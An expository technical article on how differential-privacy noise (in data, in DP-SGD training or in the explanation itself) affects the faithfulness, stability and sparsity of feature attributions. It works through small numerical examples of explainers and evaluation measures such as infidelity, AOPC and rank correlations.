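# How privacy mechanisms affect the faithfulness, stability and sparsity of feature attributions

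## What is a feature attribution, and where does privacy noise enter?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. An explainer is the method that computes these scores. Developers use attributions to debug models, and auditors use them to check what a decision was based on. Privacy mechanisms add random noise to data, to a model's training or to the explanation itself, so that outsiders can learn little about any one person. An organisation may use both attributions and privacy mechanisms when it has to explain the outputs of a model trained on medical or financial records. The noise can change an attribution's faithfulness (how well it reflects what the model computes), stability (how little it changes when it should stay the same) and sparsity (how far it concentrates on few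 features).

Explanations need protection because they disclose more than the prediction alone. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and found that explanations can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data, as well as sensitive attributes such as race or sex. In one of the studies, explanations revealed a sensitive attribute even when the model never received it.

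### One prediction, six explainers

Take a model with four inputs,

f(x) = 6x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 0·x₄,

and the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the output is 10. An attribution needs a point of comparison, the baseline, which stands for the absence of the features. With an all-zero baseline x′ = (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and the attribution is (6, 3, 1, 0): the first feature accounts for 6 of the 10 units and the fourth for none. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness:

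φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and d is the number of features.

Explainers arrive at their scores in different ways. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, often dropping the sign, and so measures how fast the output responds to a tiny change. Integrated Gradients averages that derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by how far the feature moved:

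φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example the derivative with respect to x₁ is 6 everywhere, so the first score is 1 × 6.

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with its baseline value and records the drop in the output. Replacing x₁ lowers the output from 10 to 4, so its score is again 6. SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from game theory, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. LIME runs the model on many perturbed copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving closer copies more weight. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. It weights each feature map from the last such layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect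 to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map of image regions that does not satisfy completeness.

Saliency, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP all return (6, 3, 1, 0) for the example, as does LIME if its fit has no sparsity penalty. They agree because the model is linear. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature ½, while saliency and occlusion give each feature 1, which adds up to twice the output. Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores to (0, 1), as Sarpong and Commey show. The methods can also disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six explainers and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. SHAP and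 LIME also rely on random sampling in practice (exact SHAP needs 2^d evaluations), so their scores can change between runs even without a privacy mechanism.

### Differential privacy

The leading formal standard for privacy in machine learning is differential privacy (DP). It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm, and to any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every set S of possible results,

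Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) reports that ε is usually below 1 for simple database statistics and up to 10 for deep learning. A worst-case factor of 22,000 guarantees very little, though the paper still sees advantages in a weak finite guarantee over none. It recommends a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, because a mechanism can meet the definition and still expose each record with probability δ.

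The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends on what counts as a record. If a record is a single training example and one person supplied 20 of them, that person's protection is much weaker, and Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 per person. The strength also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some papers let D′ replace a record, while others only let it add or remove one, and the guarantee under replacement is roughly twice as strong at the same ε.

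To satisfy the definition, a designer first needs the sensitivity of the quantity to be released, meaning the most it can change when one record changes. A count has sensitivity 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale S₁/ε to every number in the output, where S₁ is the sensitivity as a sum of absolute changes, and achieves δ = 0. The Gaussian mechanism uses the Euclidean length of the change, S₂, and adds normal noise with standard deviation

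σ = S₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

Where a quantity has no natural limit, the designer clips it to a fixed range first.

Local differential privacy does not assume that a trusted party holds the raw data. Each person's data is randomised before release, and the privacy bound must hold for any two inputs that person might have had. In the running example, if every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are public, the attribution is (6x₁, 3x₂, x₃, 0). Swapping one person's input for another's can then change its entries by a total of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace mechanism needs noise of scale 20, a standard deviation of about 28, on a list whose top score is 6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would leave the ranking mostly intact, but it corresponds to an ε of about 28.

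Gaussian noise is even worse for this short list, with a standard deviation of about 66 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It does better than Laplace noise when there are many features. For a 784-pixel image in which each score can change by 1, its standard deviation at the same settings is about 271, compared with roughly 2,200 for Laplace noise.

Privacy loss also accumulates. Under basic composition, the ε's and δ's of successive releases from the same data add up, so 50 releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 5. Advanced composition theorems give a smaller total ε for a slightly larger δ. When the releases use non-overlapping parts of the data, the overall privacy loss is only that of the release with the largest loss.

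### One step of private training

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced DP-SGD, which Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, calls the de facto standard for private machine learning. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves a model's parameters θ in small steps, each following the average gradient of the error over a random group of examples. DP-SGD changes the step as follows:

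1. Sample. Each of the N training examples enters the group with probability q = L/N, so the expected group size is L.
2. Clip. For every example in the group, compute its own gradient gᵢ and shorten it to length C if it is longer: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) passes unchanged.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L to get g̃.
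4. Update. Move the parameters against the noisy gradient: θ ← θ − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

Clipping limits the sum's sensitivity to C, so the noise can scale with C. Both clipping and noise affect what the model learns. Rare or hard-to-predict examples tend to have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. Cresswell identifies this as the main reason DP-SGD widens accuracy gaps between groups.

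In any single step, the noise can be larger than the average clipped gradient. With L = 600, σ = 4, C = 1 and a million parameters, the noise in g̃ has a length of about 4 × 1,000 / 600 ≈ 6.7, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most about 1. Training can still succeed because the noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels, while the gradients keep pointing in similar directions.

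A privacy accountant tracks the cumulative privacy loss over all training steps and expresses it as one ε. For L = 0.01N, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 with their own accounting method, while an older composition theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34 for the same training run. A reported ε therefore depends on the quality of the analysis as well as on the amount of noise. Training runs with the same ε can also produce quite different models. According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), the performance of DP-SGD is highly sensitive to the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate, batch size and activation function.

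### Where noise enters and whom it protects

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) sorts privacy mechanisms by whether they act before, during or after training. Noise can also enter through federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send updates instead of raw data, or through the explainer's own computation.

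| Where noise enters | What it alters | Whose data it can protect | Whose data stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records, or synthetic replacements for them | People in the training data | The person behind a later query |
| Training (DP-SGD) | The gradients | People in the training data | The person behind a query; people in any separate reference data |
| Federated updates | Each device's update, or the sum of updates | Participating users | The person behind a later query |
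| The explainer's computation | The fitting of the explanation | People in the reference data | The person behind the query |
| The finished explanation | The scores | The person behind the query, with suitable calibration | Anyone whose data the calibration leaves out |

Synthetic records have a formal privacy guarantee only if the generator that produces them satisfies DP. Any model trained only on records from such a generator has the same guarantee.

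In federated learning, either the server or the users' devices can add the privacy noise. If the server adds it, users must trust the server with their raw updates. If each of n devices adds its own noise before sending its update, no one else sees the raw updates, but the noise in the average is about √n times larger for the same guarantee per user. The guarantee can cover everything a user contributed. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) reports that McMahan and colleagues achieved this user-level protection on language models with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

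Adding noise to a finished explanation doesn't change the model or its accuracy. The protection depends on which change the noise is meant to hide. Noise calibrated to a swap of the query input protects the person behind the query, as in the local-DP calculation above. Noise of an arbitrary size may hinder a particular attack, but it doesn't provide an ε guarantee. The system also releases the prediction, and Oksuz and colleagues stress that protecting either the explanation or the prediction doesn't protect the other.

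### Post-processing

Differential privacy (DP) has a post-processing property: the guarantee still holds after any further computation on a private result, provided that computation does not depend on the private data (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*). An attribution that an explainer computes only from a DP model and a query meets this condition, so it causes no additional privacy loss for the people in the training data. If a hospital trained a model at ε = 2 and answered a million queries with Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline, the guarantee for the training records would still be ε = 2.

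Explainers can easily break that condition. SHAP usually fills in absent features from a set of reference records, and Integrated Gradients can use the average record as its baseline. If those records are private, computing each explanation uses them again. In the running example, a baseline equal to the mean of the private records makes the first score 6 × (1 − the mean of x₁), which depends directly on the private mean no matter how carefully the model was trained.

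An attribution can also reveal information about the person whose input is being explained. With a zero baseline, the attribution is (6x₁, 3x₂, x₃, 0), which is computed directly from that person's values. DP-SGD may not protect those values, because it limits what the model can reveal about its training records, and this person's input may not be one of them.

*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) describes an explainer for use when the reference data are private. Like LIME, it fits a linear model around the query, using m reference records labelled by the black-box model. It fits this model by gradient descent and adds Gaussian noise at every step. A single record can shift the gradient only by an amount proportional to 1/m, so a larger reference set needs less noise. The error bound scales roughly as √d/(mε), where d is the number of features.

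However, each new explanation uses more of the privacy budget. Patel and colleagues use post-processing to reduce the total. Once the explainer has released a private explanation, it can reuse it for a nearby query without using more of the budget.

The noise in their explainer also gives the training data a little protection when the model itself has none. The resulting ε for the training data is of the order of m times the explainer's own ε. With m = 10,000 reference records and ε = 0.1 per explanation, it is around 1,000, which is no protection in practice. A better analysis cannot improve this in general, as they show with an extreme training procedure in which the presence of one record decides whether the model labels every input +1 or −1.

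## How is faithfulness measured?

Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a text generator that is trained on explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. It learns to write what people would write, but its text need not reflect the computation behind the decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

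Inspecting an attribution by eye mostly tests plausibility. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A heat map that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but it doesn't show how the classifier told the 3 from an 8. The evidence for that is the horizontal bar and the missing strokes on the left.

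Experiments also show that the method that best matches human judgment is not always the most faithful. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They scored words by gradients, by LIME and by attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different words. Attention weights agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets. But when the researchers removed each method's highest-scoring words, the model's confidence fell further with LIME than with attention on all seven.

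### Do the scores predict changes in the output?

Suppose that noise changes the attribution in the running example from (6, 3, 1, 0) to (5, 1, 3, −2). Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure of the damage called infidelity:

INFD(φ) = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

I is a random perturbation of the input, and E is the average over perturbations. The calculation has four steps:

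1. Draw a perturbation I and subtract it from the input.
2. Multiply each score by the change in its feature and add up the products. The sum is the predicted drop in the output.
3. Run the model on the original and the perturbed input to find the actual drop.
4. Square the difference between the two drops, and average the squares over many draws.

Lower infidelity is better. If each perturbation removes one feature, the actual drops in the model's output are 6, 3, 1 and 0. The original list matches these exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The noisy list is off by −1, −2, 2 and −2, so its infidelity is the mean of the squared errors, (1 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.25.

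The infidelity of the same noisy list changes with the perturbations used. It is 5.83 if they remove every possible pair of features, and 9 if a single perturbation removes all four, because the scores add up to 7 but the output drops by 10. Errors can also cancel out. The scores of x₂ and x₃ are both wrong, but they add up to 4, which is how much the output drops when both features are removed.

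The choice of perturbation also determines which explainer does best. Yeh and colleagues proved that several established explainers each minimise infidelity for some perturbation I. The best explanation is the gradient for tiny changes to single features, occlusion for setting single features to zero, and Shapley values for a particular weighting of feature subsets. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of 0.

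The earlier product model, f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), shows how much this matters. Occlusion's scores of (1, 1) have an infidelity of 0 when one feature is removed, but 1 when both are removed together. Integrated Gradients' scores of (½, ½) have infidelities of ¼ and 0 in the same two cases. Neither explainer is better in general. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

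Infidelity also requires scores per unit of change in the feature. The formula multiplies each score by that change, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores already include it. If x₁ were 2, its Integrated Gradients score would be 12, and the formula would predict a drop of 24 when the actual drop is 12. An evaluator has to first divide such scores by the feature's distance from the baseline, or use a mask of zeros and ones in place of I.

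Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define, avoids the question of scale:

μ(φ) = corr over S of ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) ).

The evaluator draws random subsets of features, all of a fixed size. For each subset, the evaluator sets its features to their baseline values and records the drop in the output and the sum of the subset's scores. Faithfulness is measured by the correlation between the drops and the sums, and the best possible value is 1. The original list has a correlation of 1 and the noisy list about 0.78. Because the model is linear, both correlations are the same for subsets of one, two or three features.

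With many features, the evaluator can test only a sample of the subsets (20 features have 184,756 subsets of size 10), so the estimate has sampling error, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling every score or adding 5 to each changes infidelity but not the correlation.

### What happens when the top-ranked features go?

Deletion measures need only a ranking of the features. DeYoung and colleagues define two of them for a set R of important features, such as the top k in an attribution:

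comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

For a classifier, f is usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the full input. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on R. Low sufficiency means R alone was enough to support the prediction, so lower values are better, despite the name.

In the running example, the top two features in the original list are x₁ and x₂. Removing them lowers the output by 9, and keeping only them lowers it by 1. In the noisy list, the top two are x₁ and x₃. Removing them lowers the output by 7, and keeping only them lowers it by 3.

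The two results add up to 10 for both lists because the model is additive, so the contributions of R and the other features sum to a fixed total. When features interact, a feature can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), keeping only x₁ leaves the output at 1, so x₁ is sufficient. Removing x₁ also leaves the output at 1, because x₂ is still 1, so x₁ isn't necessary.

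Both measures require a choice of k. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues introduced for images, averages over many values instead. The evaluator removes regions one by one, most relevant first, and records the output after each removal:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x) − f(x after k removals)].

A higher AOPC means the output fell quickly. Under the original list, the cumulative drops are 0, 6, 9, 10 and 10, which average 7. Under the noisy list, they are 0, 6, 7, 10 and 10, which average 6.6. The evaluator can also remove the least relevant features first, and then a good ranking keeps the output high as long as possible. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) uses the area under the curve for this direction, so larger values are better in both directions. In the linear example, the average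 outputs are again 7 and 6.6.

Samek and colleagues replaced the first 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, with random values. They repeated this ten times on 5,040 images from each of three photo datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three. One of the researchers had led the development of this method. Gradient heat maps did worst, and on one dataset they did worse than a random order. The researchers say this is partly because a gradient describes a small change in a particular direction, while the test makes a large change in an arbitrary one. As with infidelity, an explainer does well when the test makes the kind of change that the explainer describes.

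Published AOPC values are rarely comparable, because papers differ in how many words they use and how they measure the drop. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and measure the drop in probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the top one to five words for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones, and measures the drop in log-probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 are equal in probability, but the second is about six times larger in log-probability. All of these scores also depend on the model's confidence and the scale of its output.

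Noise can produce negative scores, so the evaluator must also choose how to rank features. Ranking by value puts the −2 in the noisy list last and gives an AOPC of 6.6, while ranking by absolute size puts it third and gives an AOPC of 6.

A random ranking provides a baseline. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores, so LIME found words that mattered. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, where the model did poorly, the figures were 0.006 and −0.001. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) run a similar check in *BEExAI*, a benchmark for tabular data. They draw the random scores from the range of the explainer's own scores, so that both sets are on the same scale.

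The table adds a third list, which doubles every score in the original.

| Measure | Better | Original (6, 3, 1, 0) | Noisy (5, 1, 3, −2) | Doubled (12, 6, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals | Lower | 0 | 3.25 | 11.5 |
| Infidelity, all removed at once | Lower | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | Higher | 9 | 7 | 9 |
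| Sufficiency, top two | Lower | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | Higher | 7 | 6.6 | 7 |

Deletion measures can't detect the doubling, or privacy noise too small to reorder the features, because neither changes the ranking. Infidelity detects both, and it scores the doubled list, whose ranking is perfect, far worse than the noisy one. Which behaviour is right depends on how the attributions are used. The doubling doesn't affect someone who reads only the top three features, but it gives a false number to someone who reads "this feature added 12 points".

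Every row also depends on the baseline. If the baseline for x₁ were 1 instead of 0, removing x₁ would not change the output. Removing the top two features of the original list would lower the output by 3, less than the 4 from removing x₂ and x₃.

### Overlap with a known ground truth

On synthetic data, researchers know which features determine the label, so they can check how many of those features an attribution ranks near the top. Sithakoul and colleagues describe two libraries that support such tests, XAI-Bench and OpenXAI. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ are the two most important features. The original list has both in its top two, an overlap of 100%, and the noisy list has one, an overlap of 50%. If the researcher instead compares each list's top three with the three features that have nonzero weights, both lists reach 100%, because both rank x₄ last.

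Measuring overlap doesn't require perturbing the input, but the ground truth describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. If two features carry the same information, a model may rely on either. Noise in private training may also keep a model from learning a weak feature. An attribution that gives this feature a score of zero is then faithful to the model but overlaps less with the ground truth. The test is most reliable when the researcher knows both the model's weights and the process that generated the data, as in the linear example, but this rules out most models that need explaining. Sithakoul and colleagues add that synthetic data may not represent real-world conditions.

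The same calculation measures plausibility rather than faithfulness when it compares attributions with passages that human readers marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report this overlap separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that they create unnatural inputs. A photo with grey squares over the dog's head is unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar squares. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) attribute this argument to Hooker and colleagues and report experiments suggesting that the problem is serious.

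One study ranked more than 15 explainers on an image classifier by deletion score, using over 2,000 images, and varied the baseline, which is what replaces the deleted pixels. The baselines included noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages and partly filtered versions of the image. The ranking depended heavily on the baseline, so an evaluator could favour a particular explainer through the choice of baseline.

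They also proved that the effect occurs even in simple models. For f(x) = 6x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 4), setting a feature to zero changes the output by 6 for x₁ and 12 for x₂, so the best ranking is by weight times value, as in Integrated Gradients or occlusion. Adding random noise with a mean of ½ to a feature changes the output on average by 3 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so the best ranking is by weight alone, as in gradient saliency.

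Insertion, the reverse test, starts from a fully erased image and restores the most important pixels first. It ranked explainers much more consistently than deletion did across 11 baselines. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of an insertion score came from images far from the model's training data, while 80% of a deletion score came from fairly natural images. They think insertion rankings are stable because they mostly favor explainers that make the image look natural again in few steps. This stability is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

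An evaluator can address the objection by retraining the model. In the ROAR procedure of Hooker and colleagues, the evaluator removes the top-ranked features, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has seen altered inputs in training, unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. ROAR requires a separate training run for every combination of explainer and fraction of features removed, so testing six explainers at five fractions requires 30 models. If each run used ε = 2 on the same private records and the evaluator published the results, basic composition would give a total ε of 60.

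Retraining also produces a different model from the one that the attribution explained. Suppose the original model relied on one of two identical features. An attribution that points to that feature is correct, but a model retrained without it can use the copy and keep its accuracy, so the attribution looks wrong.

Another approach keeps the original model and replaces the removed features with realistic values. The ROAD measure does this by estimating missing pixels with a noisy linear method. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision models for vehicles, favors ROAD over insertion and deletion because ROAD avoids the shift in distribution, and over ROAR because ROAD needs no retraining.

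Replacing a feature with a realistic value can restore the information that the test was meant to remove. In the four-input example, suppose that x₄ always equals x₁ in the data. A method that fills in x₁ from the remaining features then recovers its exact value from x₄. The output doesn't change, so x₁ appears irrelevant even though it has the largest weight. Sarpong and Commey describe a related problem for Shapley values. Replacing absent features with reference values and averaging over values that fit the remaining features give the same result only when the features are independent. Averaging stays close to real data, but it requires an estimate of how every feature depends on the others.

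Picard and colleagues measured this trade-off. For each baseline, they recorded how much information it removed, judged by the fall in the model's raw class scores, and how unfamiliar the resulting image was, judged by its distance from other images in the model's internal representation. None of the existing baselines did well on both measures, and filling in the removed pixels with an image-generating model didn't solve the problem. Many baselines also weren't neutral, because the classifier confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the baseline.

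Their alternative is an image optimised to activate none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. It improved the trade-off, but each model needs its own image. Private and non-private models would therefore be tested with different replacement images, making their scores harder to compare. For tabular data, the options are simpler, but the best choice is no clearer. Sithakoul and colleagues use zero as the replacement value because it tends to bring a neural network's output close to zero, and they call for more research on how the choice affects the results.

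Even with a perfect replacement, these tests would not fully measure faithfulness as defined. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion measure only the output. They don't test whether the model processes the altered input through the same internal computation as the original. An attribution may therefore identify pixels that control the output in the test without describing how the model processed the original image.

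### When the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model with four features outputs 20 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and the baseline is all zeros. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions of this output.

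| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The first attribution matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But x₁ has most of its effect in combination with other features. With only x₂ present, it produces an output of 1, so keeping just the top two features, x₁ and x₂, lowers the output by 19. Removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 14, because x₃ and x₄ together still produce 6, while removing x₃ and x₄ leaves an output of 1, a drop of 19.

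The model is a reasonable one, since adding a feature never lowers its output, and dividing its outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking. Even the linear model above produces a reversal, because the noisy list scores better than the doubled one on infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness. These constructed cases prove that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Shanklin and colleagues also cite empirical support from Tomsett and colleagues, whose tests showed that measures of saliency maps don't all capture the same notion of fidelity.

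They trace the disagreement to what an attribution is supposed to mean. A list of scores can be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of features, or a selection of the features that matter most. Infidelity tests the prediction. A selection can mean that the output depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests. The researchers rewrite eight published measures in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which response counts as evidence for the attribution, and how to combine the results.

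On this view, better measurement alone won't make the criteria agree. Shanklin and colleagues advise evaluators to choose a measure that fits the explanation's use, and to report and justify that choice. The justification can come from what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. *NObSP* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, is more pragmatic. It treats no single measure as neutral between types of explainer, so it reports several and states the bias of each where relevant. For coarse heat maps, it deletes whole regions, because deleting single pixels would test a level of detail that the maps don't have.

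Shanklin and colleagues apply their advice to credit decisions in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Their example used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead for an approved applicant close to the approval threshold, because the stated reasons should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

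How attributions should treat interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

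Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that case but fail when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. Before testing whether a notice is faithful, a lender therefore has to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility for the refusal or identify the most useful correction.

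## How is stability measured?

A lender's system might give different reasons when it explains the same refusal twice because of a small correction to the applicant's data, random sampling in the explainer, a retrained model or fresh privacy noise. Researchers use "stability" for all four cases. An attribution can be stable in one case and unstable in another, so a stability score means little unless the paper states what changed between explanations.

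| What changes | What stays the same | What a large difference can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and random draws | The model or the explainer reacts sharply near this input |
| The explainer's random draws | Model and input | The explainer used too few samples |
| The training seed | Training data, training method and input | The new model works differently |
| The privacy noise | Everything else | The noise is large compared with the scores |

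A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

### Small changes to the input

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues define alongside infidelity, is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a radius r:

SENS(φ, x, r) = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖.

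The local Lipschitz estimate divides each change by the distance that the input moved:

LIP(φ, x, r) = max over 0 < ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖.

Lower is better for both max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate. In the running example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns (6x₁, 3x₂, x₃, 0). This list changes most when only x₁ moves, so at r = 0.1 the max-sensitivity is 0.6 and the Lipschitz estimate is 6. Gradient saliency returns (6, 3, 1, 0) for every input, so it scores 0 on both. The two explainers give the same list at (1, 1, 1, 1) and differ in stability only because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

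The Lipschitz estimate can be infinite. For example, the gradient of max(0, x), a common building block of neural networks, jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Dividing that jump by smaller and smaller distances gives ratios that grow without limit, while the max-sensitivity is 1.

Researchers usually estimate max-sensitivity by trying a fixed number of small random perturbations and keeping the largest change in the explanation (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024, *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*). The estimate can miss the true maximum, and it tends to grow with the number of tries. Average sensitivity uses the mean change instead. Bhatt and colleagues also count only neighbours with the same model output, so that a change in the prediction cannot account for a change in the explanation.

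A deliberate search finds worse cases than random sampling does. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues used gradient descent to search for tiny image changes that lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels without changing the predicted class. They tested ten explainers on three medical datasets, and some clearly resisted the attack better than others. Under ordinary corruption, such as JPEG compression, the results depended on the similarity measure, because some explainers kept the highlighted regions in place while others kept individual pixel scores closer to their original values.

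When privacy noise is involved, an evaluator should put attributions on a common scale before comparing models, because doubling every score doubles the max-sensitivity. The evaluator also has to hold the noise fixed while changing the input. If a system adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the four scores, two explanations of the same input typically differ by about 1.4, more than twice the 0.6 caused by changing the input.

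### Comparing two lists

When the explainer, the training seed or the privacy noise changes, the input stays the same, and researchers compare the two resulting lists directly. Four measures are common:

- Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k. The related Jaccard index divides by the number of features that appear in either set.
- Spearman correlation compares ranks. Without ties it is 1 − 6ΣΔᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)), where Δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and d is the number of features.
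- Kendall correlation looks at every pair of features. It is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.
- Sign agreement is the share of features whose scores have the same sign in both lists.

The results for the original list (6, 3, 1, 0) and the noisy list (5, 1, 3, −2) depend on whether the evaluator ranks by signed or absolute score.

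| Measure | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With signed scores, the only difference is that x₂ and x₃ trade places. With absolute scores, the feature with a score of −2 moves up to third place and x₂ falls from second to fourth. Ranking by absolute scores halves the Spearman correlation although the lists are the same, so a paper has to state whether it ranked signed or absolute scores. Sign agreement also needs a convention for zeros. It is 3/4 if a zero and a negative score count as a disagreement, and 1 if the evaluator leaves out features with a zero score.

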